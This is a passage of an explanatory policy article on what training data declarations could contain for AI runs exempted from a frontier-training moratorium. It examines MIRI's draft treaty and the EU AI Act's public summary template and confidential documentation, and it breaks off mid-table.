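# Training data summaries for AI training runs exempted from a moratorium

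## What a training data declaration is, and why an exempted run would need one

A training data declaration is an AI developer's statement to an authority of what data a model learns from. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to publish something similar, a summary of the content they trained on. Declarations would have a different use under a moratorium on frontier AI training, meaning a legal ban or cap on training models at least as capable as the best in existence.

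No such moratorium is in force as of December 2026. If one came into force, it would probably allow exceptions, because a blanket ban would also stop work that its supporters want, such as medical models or research on making AI safer. An exempted run is a training run that the moratorium would otherwise forbid or restrict, but that an authority has specially approved. Officials need to know what they are approving, including how much computing the run will use and what data it will train on. One draft treaty would even open all training data to inspectors.

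### How a language model learns from data

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones and average about three quarters of an English word. Given a string of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training software feeds in real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely.

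Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens during pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki, the chief scientist at OpenAI, holds that the field's many other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

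The usual measure of progress in pretraining is the loss. For each token of a text that the model has not seen, developers take the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct token and compute −ln *p*. The loss is the average of these values over the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 in this example. This means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

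After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in post-training, which uses smaller, chosen sets of data and tasks. Some of the data consists of example conversations. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest. Unlike a pretraining corpus, the material for reinforcement learning consists largely of problems and ways to grade them, and much of the text the model learns from is its own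 output, which does not exist until the run starts.

Long before that, developers choose and weight the pretraining data. They collect web pages, books, code and other material, strip out menus and advertising, and remove duplicates and text they judge to be poor. Then they set weights that determine how often the training software draws on each kind of content. Suppose a developer has collected 90 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion tokens of code. The developer plans a run of 100 billion tokens, 30% of them code, so the software will go through the code three times and use only 70 billion of the web tokens. A declaration that listed only "10% code" would be accurate for the collected data, but it could mislead a reader about the code used in training by a factor of three.

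### The compute formula

The standard estimate of the computing that a pretraining run needs is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens that the model processes, repeats included, and C is the total in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The 6 comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work, which adds 4. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those N counts only the parameters in use.

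A developer with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between a bigger model and more data. The best-known rule for balancing the two is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed in 2022 with a model named Chinchilla. By that rule, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, and training it takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, close to a million times larger, would train a model with roughly 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The rule is only a starting point, because developers often train well past 20 tokens per parameter to get a smaller model that costs less to run.

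Officials who know a run's compute (C) and number of parameters (N) can also use the formula to check the declaration, because the number of training tokens is D ≈ C / 6N. If the result is 18 trillion tokens and the declaration accounts for 5 trillion, the declaration is incomplete. The formula can't show what the tokens contain.

### Why compute figures would not be enough

A moratorium would most likely rest on a compute ceiling measured in FLOP, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. A ceiling works reasonably well for a ban but less well for exemptions, where officials approve a run for a particular purpose, because runs with different training data may have similar compute logs. For example, a model trained on medical records and a general assistant trained on code and web text could use the same chips for the same number of weeks. Compute logs may also look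 alike for two general models when only one has papers on dangerous viruses in its training data.

How much a compute ceiling would catch is also uncertain. In a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) discusses Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. backslashN considers this bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that the disclosure covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may have used more. The correction is fair, but it weakens backslashN's point only somewhat. If capable models need less compute than people assumed, a moratorium would need a lower ceiling, more ordinary runs would need exemptions, and officials would have to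 sort them by something other than size.

The proposals now in circulation for slowing frontier training do not include data declarations. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter's full text, as thezvi reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, contains no request about training data. In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes five principles, which include risk assessments and speed limits. Stanton (2026) describes all five in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and none is a data declaration.

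A training data declaration would still fit naturally into Amodei's plan. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment every time they begin training a frontier model, and the government could block training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that the government would also block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A developer who has to satisfy officials before training is in much the same position as an applicant for an exemption, and it is hard to see how anyone could assess the risks of a run without knowing what data the model will learn from.

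*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) comes closer to covering data, though its subject is compute. It proposes that each company keep a database of everything its chips do, and its sample log has a "Data" column. The entries are labels. One pairs a training script with a named web mix, and another pairs an evaluation script with a named set of reinforcement learning environments. An auditor could use such a log to see which mix a run used and whether the name changed halfway through, but would need a second document, in effect a data declaration, to find out what was in the mix. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, which cover the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute, but none that covers training data.

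### What a declaration could describe

Four fields cover most of the information that existing laws and proposals require, or could usefully require. Source categories describe whether the data came from public datasets, web crawling, licences, users or other models. The domain mix is the share of the training data in each kind of content, such as code, mathematics, science or general web text. The synthetic share is the part that an AI model wrote or rewrote. It includes data used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Hazardous-content filtering removes data that could teach a model dangerous skills, such as weapons-related biology, before training starts.

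For an imaginary run, the entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source categories | 80% web crawl, 12% licensed books and journals, 8% output of other models | Which sites, which publishers, which models |
| Domain mix | 60% general web text, 25% code, 10% mathematics, 5% science | The quality of the material, and how often the model sees it again |
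| Synthetic share | 8% of training tokens | What the generating model wrote about, and how many of the crawled pages are AI-written too |
| Hazardous-content filtering | An automatic filter removed 0.5% of documents, mostly on weapons-related biology | How much dangerous material the filter missed |

The fields overlap, so adding percentages across rows would count some data more than once. For example, a mathematics problem written by a stronger model belongs under source, domain and synthetic share. The filtering entry differs from the others because it describes what the developer removed, which a reader cannot confirm from a list of the data that remained.

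### Who reads it, and when

How much a declaration can contain depends on who will read it. A public declaration is the most widely useful because authors can look for their own work in it and researchers can compare developers. But competitors read it too, so developers have good reason to keep it general. A detailed public list of what a filter removed could also help someone find the dangerous material.

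A developer can give a regulator exact proportions, dataset names and filter error rates if the regulator keeps them confidential. According to Stanton, Amodei similarly wants key sensitive details of risk information in general to go to independent evaluators or regulators. Confidentiality protects the developer's secrets, but the regulator still has only the developer's word for the figures.

An inspector on site can open the files, draw samples and count. The closest current arrangement is Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. Anthropic has said it will give such evaluators access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It matters whether this includes the training corpus, because an inspector who could see the risk team's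 reports but not the corpus would be checking one company document against another.

When a declaration is made matters about as much as who reads it. A declaration made before training lets officials refuse the run or ask for a stricter filter while the change is still easy to make. But it is only a plan, because developers may adjust the mix partway through and most of the text for reinforcement learning does not exist yet. A declaration made at release can be a complete record, but by then the model exists and the developer may have used it internally for months. Some models are never released. This is presumably why Amodei's risk assessments would be due at the start of training and again at internal deployment. For an exempted run, it seems sensible to have the developer file a declaration before training and a corrected one when training ends, with the differences marked.

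### What to declare, and whether it reveals capability

How useful a declaration would be to an authority depends partly on what the developer has to declare. Each extra field makes more work for the developer, gives officials more to read, and adds information that could leak. A field is worth including if a different answer could change the decision on the exemption and somebody can check the answer.

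The other question is whether officials can predict a model's capability, as measured by tests, from a summary of its training data. They may be able to, at least roughly, because a model learns from its data, and one that has seen no code will not write good programs. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but developers measure loss by testing a model they have already begun to train, and nobody can determine it from a list of sources.

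Post-training weakens the link further. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that two models can be about equally good at predicting text after pretraining and still end up with very different capabilities, although similar losses do not prove that the two had the same pretraining data. An official with a perfect account of the pretraining corpora would have had little warning of the gap. An account of the reinforcement learning tasks might have helped more.

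A declaration that covered only the pretraining corpus could also push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage officials would know least about. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would give companies a similar incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

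## A draft treaty that opens all training data to inspectors

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft agreement for a moratorium, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training until developers can proceed safely. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An international authority, the Coalition Technical Body, would do the daily work under a council on which the US and China would each hold a veto. No government has adopted the draft, and its authors acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

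### The thresholds

Article IV of the draft sorts training runs by FLOP. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval, and the developer's government must report it to the Technical Body before it starts. The draft bans training above 10²⁴. A lower ceiling of 10²³ applies to post-training, which in the draft includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Many such models are free to download, so nobody could stop people from using them, but a ceiling could prevent large modifications.

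These thresholds are low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the 10²⁴ limit costs around a million dollars. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the limit allows, and a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a hundred times as much. At the bottom of the monitored band, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

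The compute formula can be used to estimate how much data inspectors would face. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²² FLOP trains a model with about 9 billion parameters on about 180 billion tokens. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP trains one with about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. A developer who wanted a smaller model that takes less compute to run could use the same 10²⁴ FLOP to train one with 8 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens.

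### What inspectors could see

For a run that needs approval, the report would have to include all training code, all training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Technical Body staff would get supervised access to all the data, either at the training facility or through a secure channel approved by the Technical Body. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the example of staff reviewing the data in person at a secure facility. The developer's side would log the access, in as much detail as the data's sensitivity warrants, and protect the files against copying and unauthorised disclosure. The Technical Body could refuse a run solely because the access was insufficient.

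On-site inspectors representing the US and China must also approve the run in writing. Either side can withhold approval or demand changes, but the inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the facility. Article IV specifies one check for them to make, that the training code uses only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Technical Body, and there is no corresponding list for data. The whitelist might affect data indirectly, because the draft counts data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. But an inspector could not use a rule about how developers make data to decide whether a corpus may contain virology papers.

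Developers often adjust a run after it has started, so the Technical Body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer would report each one when making it. The draft does not define "small". Raising the share of code from 25% to 27% would presumably qualify, but adding papers on dangerous viruses halfway through probably should not, even if the papers made up a much smaller share of the tokens. The Technical Body could also request checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour.

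### Carveouts above the ban

Paragraph 4 of Article IV covers the exempted runs. The Technical Body may authorise carveouts for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, unless a member of the council vetoes them. A carveout can allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the Technical Body's oversight, and can create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

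The categories are based on a model's purpose, and a developer can state any purpose. Compute logs may not show whether a model is a medical model or a general assistant, so it is odd that paragraph 4 contains no condition about data. An authority that granted a medical carveout would want to know at least what share of the tokens was medical and why the rest was included.

### The earlier version and later ones

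An earlier version is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The site's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains the full text with notes. The training rules, which also appear there separately as *Article IV*, have the same numerical limits as the later version but differ in several ways that matter for data.

| Provision | Earlier version | November 2025 version |
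|---|---|---|
| Runs to report | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | All runs above 10²² FLOP |
| Required in the report | Training code and a FLOP estimate | Training code, training data and a FLOP estimate |
| Access to data | Supervised and logged | Supervised and logged, on site or through approved secure means |
| If the authority does not answer | The run has approval after 30 days, unless the authority extends the period | The run cannot start without written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
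| Who receives information about the run | The authority alone, unless it finds a violation | The authority, the US and China |
| Carveouts | Two-thirds vote of a 15-member council | Decision of the Technical Body, with a US or Chinese veto |

The 30-day rule made the earlier system closer to notification than to licensing, and If Anyone Builds It describes it as "reporting but not approval". An understaffed authority would have approved runs by default, without reading the data. The earlier version also required reporting only up to 10²⁴ FLOP, so on a literal reading the data clause did not cover the largest exempted runs, which were subject only to unspecified "oversight". The November version covers every run above 10²² FLOP, including these.

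The data clause has not changed since. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes the same report and the same supervised access. In the July 2026 conference version, which has the same title as the original, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) keep the thresholds and refer readers to the full paper for the text of the agreement. The MIRI governance team's blog, whose latest post is from September 2026, lists no revised draft.

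### Why the limit is on computing

The draft treaty limits FLOP, though its drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do. The notes to If Anyone Builds It explain that before training, "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" what a new AI will be able to do. Tests after training may come too late if the model is already dangerous. Developers can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring chips.

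Under Article IV, inspectors could see the whole corpus and the code, but the authors still do not expect anyone to predict the resulting model's capabilities with confidence. A data summary contains less information than the corpus, so it could not support a confident prediction either. It might support a rough one, which could be enough to send a suspicious application back for questions. The authors rely on tests to measure capabilities. The newer draft largely retains Article XIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, under which the authority may evaluate finished models and use the results to revise the thresholds.

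The FLOP limit's effectiveness depends on data because, as MIRI acknowledges, better data can produce a more capable model with less computing. Scaling laws, the formulas that developers use to forecast a large run's loss from smaller ones, assume that data quality stays fixed. Even a correct forecast of the loss would still have to be translated into real abilities. MIRI therefore describes the 10²⁴ limit as a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence within it using the algorithms and data quality available before the agreement. *Data-Centric AI Governance*, a 2024 paper, rejects as outdated the idea that the models using the most computing drive the risk, and argues for governing data and models together.

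Inspectors could help reduce the risk in MIRI's gamble by looking for data that was much better than anything available before the agreement. However, the notes on Article IV don't specify what staff should look for. They explain only that access has to be restricted because sensitive information could leak, such as health records, banking data, classified material and trade secrets.

### Trillions of tokens and no index

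Under the current draft, the developer would meet Article IV's data requirement by opening the storage system to inspectors. The article does not require a summary, a domain mix, a synthetic share or any test for hazardous content. The Technical Body could ask for all of these, because it may request additional documents, and annexes not yet written might make them compulsory.

A person who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 45,000 years to read 1.8 trillion tokens. Inspectors would have to use software. They could start with folder names and file sizes, but the developer chose the names. To search the text quickly, they would need an index, a table of which documents contain which words. Building one for trillions of tokens takes a lot of computing, and because the data cannot leave the facility, the job would probably run on the developer's own machines. A search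 for the name of a virus would return news reports and history books along with laboratory methods. Random samples, which China's rules already use, represent common material well but can easily miss a few hundred dangerous documents.

With enough time, inspectors could work out a domain mix themselves, using the training code to see how often the software draws on each dataset and a classifier to label the documents. Having the developer supply the figures and inspectors check them would be much more efficient. Full access is mainly useful for testing a summary, which the draft doesn't provide.

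In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) propose something close to the missing document, a mandatory report that developers and data vendors would file on the size, sources, composition, filtering and later changes of their datasets. The paper is not about a moratorium, and the reports are one of its 15 measures. Others include automatic filtering of malicious content and identity checks on data vendors' customers. Together, the identity checks and the vendors' reports could give officials a second set of records to compare with developers' reports. If a vendor had sold 40 billion tokens of chemistry text to a developer whose report did not mention chemistry, officials would know which files to inspect first.

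The comparison would not work for data a developer made itself, because no vendor would have a record of it. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that data is easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise, which makes it harder to track than chips.

Other proposals for licensing or evaluating advanced AI are no more specific about data. Anthropic's *NTIA Comment* (2023) recommended that developers register models with their national government before training. Its examples of what to register included the type of model, the computing infrastructure and safety plans, but not the training data. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to give the Secretary of Energy the training data on request and could not deploy a model without complying. The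 penalty would be at least $1 million a day. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a member of its governance team welcomes the bill but regrets that it requires no disclosure before training begins.

A newer bill comes closer to a moratorium with exemptions. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit system run by a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose secretary would have complete access to laboratories' digital and physical infrastructure. That could include the training corpus, but Wilkins mentions no separate declaration of data. Access without a declaration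 would leave officials with the same problem as Article IV.

### Secrecy and workload

Developers would object that inspectors from a rival country could learn their methods. The ban on copying protects hospital records better than it protects a training recipe, because an inspector can remember that a developer used 30% code and trained on it three times. The November draft also has the Technical Body share information about declared runs with both the US and China. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that the US would give up its lead in AI, but they consider both less serious than the danger of a race to superintelligence.

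A recipe would be worth less under the agreement, since nobody could use it for an unapproved run above the monitored threshold. It would still be valuable to a country planning to leave or running a secret project. Summaries might make this problem worse, because the domain mix fits on one page, unlike a corpus. A sensible compromise would be to give the full figures to a few cleared staff and send the two governments only a decision and the reasons for it. MIRI's team has also worked on ways to monitor chips without exposing what they process, though an inspector could not learn what the data meant from these methods alone.

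The workload could be heavy for both sides. A well-funded university laboratory could carry out the smallest monitored runs, and each of these would need inspectors from two countries on site. The earlier version's 30-day rule limited delays somewhat. The newer version has no deadline, so a shortage of inspectors would hold up research. Carveouts with a presumption of approval would shorten the queue, but only if officials could tell quickly whether a run qualified. A short declaration is more useful for that than a disk full of files.

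Developers could produce much of a declaration with little effort. They already give their training software a list of datasets and the weight of each, so that part requires little more than an export. Labelling documents by subject and estimating how many web pages were written by AI would take more work. An authority could ask small laboratories for only the dataset list and require the full set of fields from anyone seeking a carveout above 10²⁴ FLOP.

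### Data that does not exist yet

The clause requires the report to include all training data before the run starts, but the draft's definition of a training run covers reinforcement learning and self-play, in which the model produces much of its own data as it runs. More staff and better software would not solve this problem.

Each batch of scored answers changes the model's parameters, so a slightly different model produces the next batch. The thousandth batch therefore depends on the 999 updates before it, and the only general way to find out what it will contain is to run the training.

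The undeclared part can be very large. Suppose a developer has 100,000 problems averaging 200 tokens, or 20 million tokens to show an inspector. If the model attempts each problem 64 times and writes 2,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 12.8 billion tokens. The inspector would have seen less than 0.2% of the text used in the run. Undeclared text is also added when a second model writes new exercises during the run, or when the model learns to use a search engine and reads pages that nobody selected in advance.

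On a strict reading of Article IV, no developer could file a complete report for a run that generates its training data as it proceeds, and the Technical Body would have to refuse it. A more workable rule would require developers to declare everything that determines how the data will be generated: the starting model, the problems, the graders, any other models that write material, and the planned number of attempts. They would save the generated text during the run and cover it in the corrected declaration at the end. The problems and graders deserve the closest reading before approval. For example, tasks that reward a model for finding software vulnerabilities show what the developer is training it to do, even before it has written any answers.

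## The EU template for public summaries, and the confidential form beside it

MIRI's draft treaty would give officials all the data and no summary. In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary for every general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including models that are free to download. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do.

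Developers have to use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025. The form has tick-boxes and short text fields in three parts: general information, data sources and data processing. It covers every stage of training from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not the documents that a finished model retrieves while answering a question.

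### What the summary is for, and when it is due

The summary's main purpose is to protect rights. Recital 107, in the Act's preamble, says it should help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights". The Commission's notice adds other uses. People could find out whether a developer trained on their personal data, companies that build on a model could check how diverse its data was, and customers could see whether a developer had used their data or distilled their models. Researchers could study the "potential risks and harms associated with the data", which is the listed use closest to safety, but nobody uses the summary to decide whether a run may go ahead.

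This explains many of the choices in the template. For example, a developer has to describe how its web crawlers treat paywalls, which matters a great deal to a newspaper and hardly at all to an official worried about biological weapons.

The developer must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. If it trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the content significantly. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too hard to retrieve. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), by the digital policy organisation Open Future, warns that developers could pass off new models as updates of old ones to prolong this grace period.

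A summary published at the model's release would come too late to affect the decision to exempt the run. There might be no summary at all, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that obtained an exemption for safety research and kept the model in its laboratory would not have to publish one.

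The template's "Model dependencies" field would be useful in any declaration. A developer that has modified an existing model must name that model and link to its summary, and then describes only the data used for the modification. An authority that limited the post-training of older models, as MIRI's draft does, would need the same information to know which model a run started from.

### Size and types of content

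In the first part of the template, the developer lists the modalities in the training data (text, images, audio, video or other) and ticks one of three size ranges for each. The ranges for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The cutoffs between ranges are 1 million and 1 billion images for image data, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video.

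Next to the size, the developer describes the types of content in general terms. The Commission's examples for text include "scientific text", "press publications" and "source code". No field records the share of each type, so a developer can write "source code" whether code makes up 1% of the tokens or 60%. Other fields cover the languages in the data and the date of the newest material.

The Commission deliberately omitted shares, explaining in paragraph 22 of the notice that developers need not reveal the "exact mix and composition" of their sources. It wanted to keep developers' methods of curating data confidential. The AI company xAI has raised the same concern against California's disclosure law. Open Future, which had drafted a rival template with the Mozilla Foundation, wanted precise figures for dataset size and composition and regards the broad ranges as a retreat under industry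 pressure.

### One box for very different runs

The compute formula, C ≈ 6 × N × D, shows roughly how broad the ranges are. At 20 tokens per parameter, runs at the two thresholds in MIRI's draft, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, use about 0.18 trillion and 1.8 trillion tokens. The developers of both runs would tick "1 billion to 10 trillion", although one run uses a hundred times as much compute as the other.

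The edges of the box are much further apart than that. At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so

C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

C is about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with 1 billion tokens and about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 10 trillion. The middle box therefore covers runs that differ in compute by a factor of up to 100 million. The smallest could be a student's experiment, while the largest exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models).

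The boxes can also put runs in the wrong order, because developers don't have to follow the 20-token rule:

| Training run | Parameters | Text tokens | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 1 billion to 10 trillion |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1 billion to 10 trillion |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, smaller model | 8 billion | 21 trillion | More than 10 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 410 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1 billion to 10 trillion |

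The run in the last row uses 20 times as much computing as the one above it but falls in a lower box. An official who sorted applications by these boxes would wrongly look first at the run that uses less computing.

Repeated training on the same data adds to the uncertainty. The template measures the data after the developer cleans it and before training, so it apparently counts each document once. A developer who made three passes over 9 trillion tokens would have trained on 27 trillion but would still tick the middle box. The developer may also leave out "dynamic datasets", which presumably include data that grows during the run.

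### The six source categories

The second part of the template divides the data into public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled web content, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The detail required varies a lot between these categories, and providers don't have to state what share of the total any of them makes up.

**Public datasets** are free collections that anyone can download. The developer has to name and link to the large ones, those that each make up more than 3% of the run's public data in the same modality. There can be at most 33 of these per modality. The rest need only a general description. Developers may not split a dataset to get below the threshold.

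Because the threshold is a percentage, a developer may have to name a dataset in a small run but not in a large one. Suppose a developer trains two models using only public text, and both runs include the same collection of biomedical papers, with 20 billion tokens. In a run on 180 billion tokens, the papers make up 11% of the data, and the developer must name them. In a run on 1.8 trillion tokens, they make up 1.1%, and the developer only has to cover them in the general description.

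**Private datasets** get the least detail when they are licensed. The developer ticks one box to confirm that it has commercial licences with rightsholders, and another for the modality. The Commission's reason is that the rightsholders already know, because they are parties to the agreements. That is a good reason in a copyright rule but not in a moratorium, where the reader is an official who is not a party to the licences. A developer that had licensed an entire archive of virology journals would disclose only that it had licensed text. For other private datasets, such as those bought from data brokers, the developer names the main ones if they are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.

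**Crawled content** is content the developer's own software has collected from websites. The developer names its crawlers, gives the period of collection and describes the kinds of site they visited. It must also list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken from them. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. If a large company's crawlers had visited 5 million domains, the list would have 500,000 entries, but it would not have to show how much content came from each. A small site with detailed laboratory methods could easily be among the 4.5 million left out. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they took content from a site not on the list.

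How to calculate the 10% is also unclear. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that the template did not specify whether the figure applied to each modality or to all of them together, or how to measure size. Open Future gives the example of a model trained mainly on text, where a single list for all modalities could leave out the sites that supplied its images and videos. If the developer measured size in bytes, the list could instead leave out the sites that supplied text, since video files are far larger. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the 10% rule without answering either question.

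An easier way to avoid the list is to use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that counts as a public dataset. A developer who downloads its snapshots has to name them but does not have to provide the list of websites that would be required if it had collected the same pages with its own crawler.

Under **User data**, the developer answers yes or no to whether it used conversations with its AI models for training, and whether it used data from its other products, such as email or social media. It then describes the products in general terms.

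The **synthetic data** section has a yes-or-no box and fields for the modality and the names of the general-purpose models that generated the data, if they are on the market. The names help in judging capability, because a model that learns from a much stronger one may pick up some of its skills. But there is no field for the amount, so a developer that used a stronger model to write 1% of its tokens would give the same answers as one that used it to write 90%.

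The developer has to disclose even less when the generating model is not on the market. It must "provide information" about the model, but it has to give a general description of the model's own training data only if that data is known and the description is needed to protect rights or prevent evasion. A laboratory's most capable models may be unreleased, so the strongest generating models could be the hardest to identify.

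The boundaries of the category cause problems too. It excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", for example by writing captions for images, but it is hard to say whether that exclusion covers a web page that a model has rewritten in clearer prose. Synthetic datasets that are free to download belong under public datasets. The section is about training on the output of "another AI model", which doesn't fit text that the model being trained produces during reinforcement learning.

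**Other sources** is the remaining category and has a single narrative field. It covers books the developer has scanned, data human workers have labelled, and presumably a model's own attempts at problems.

### Opt-outs, illegal content and lawful but dangerous text

The third part of the template covers two kinds of data processing. EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, which is usually called opting out. The developer must describe how it finds and respects these opt-outs and state whether it has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

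In the other field, developers describe their measures for removing illegal content, such as blacklists, keywords and automatic classifiers. The Commission's examples of illegal content are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. Scientific papers on how viruses spread or cause disease are not on the list, because publishing and reading them is generally legal. A developer could therefore truthfully give the same answer in this field whether it had filtered out all such papers or kept them all.

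The Commission also rules out "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A developer that had sought out more virology data would therefore not report that here either. It could mention a hazardous-content filter in an optional box at the end, though the Commission intends that box for information relevant to people's rights.

Even the answers about illegal content may lack detail. Open Future objects that the template requires only a general description, so a developer could comply with a sentence about "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation have since developed a method for judging the summaries developers publish, in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026).

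### What the AI Office can get in confidence

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask developers for more information than the public sees. The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that developers must draw up. For data, this includes "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies", "the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics", and how the developer obtained and selected the data. The list is a minimum, and the level of detail depends on "the size and risk profile of the model", so the AI Office could reasonably expect more about a frontier model than about a small one.

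For models with systemic risk, the annex adds evaluation results, adversarial testing and a description of the system's architecture, but no further fields about data. Companies that build products on a model get less under the European Commission's *Annex 12*, which gives them only the type and provenance of the data and the methods of curation.

Developers who sign the Code of Practice commit to recording all this in a standard *Model Documentation Form*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) describes the form as a user-friendly way to compile the information. It uses the same six source categories as the public template and adds fields that are not made public. One covers the methods used to obtain and select data, including "models and methods used to generate synthetic data where applicable". The field for scope and main characteristics covers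 "domain (e.g. healthcare, science, law,...)", geography and language. Another covers methods to detect "unsuitable data sources considering the model's intended uses".

A developer could describe its filtering of hazardous content in this last field, because the field is "not limited to" illegal content. But the developer decides what is unsuitable. The form also requires a description of methods only "if any" exist, so a developer with no filter for dangerous biology could leave the subject out.

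The public and confidential fields compare as follows. The Model Report in the right-hand column is a separate document for models with systemic risk.

| Subject | Public summary | Confidential documents |
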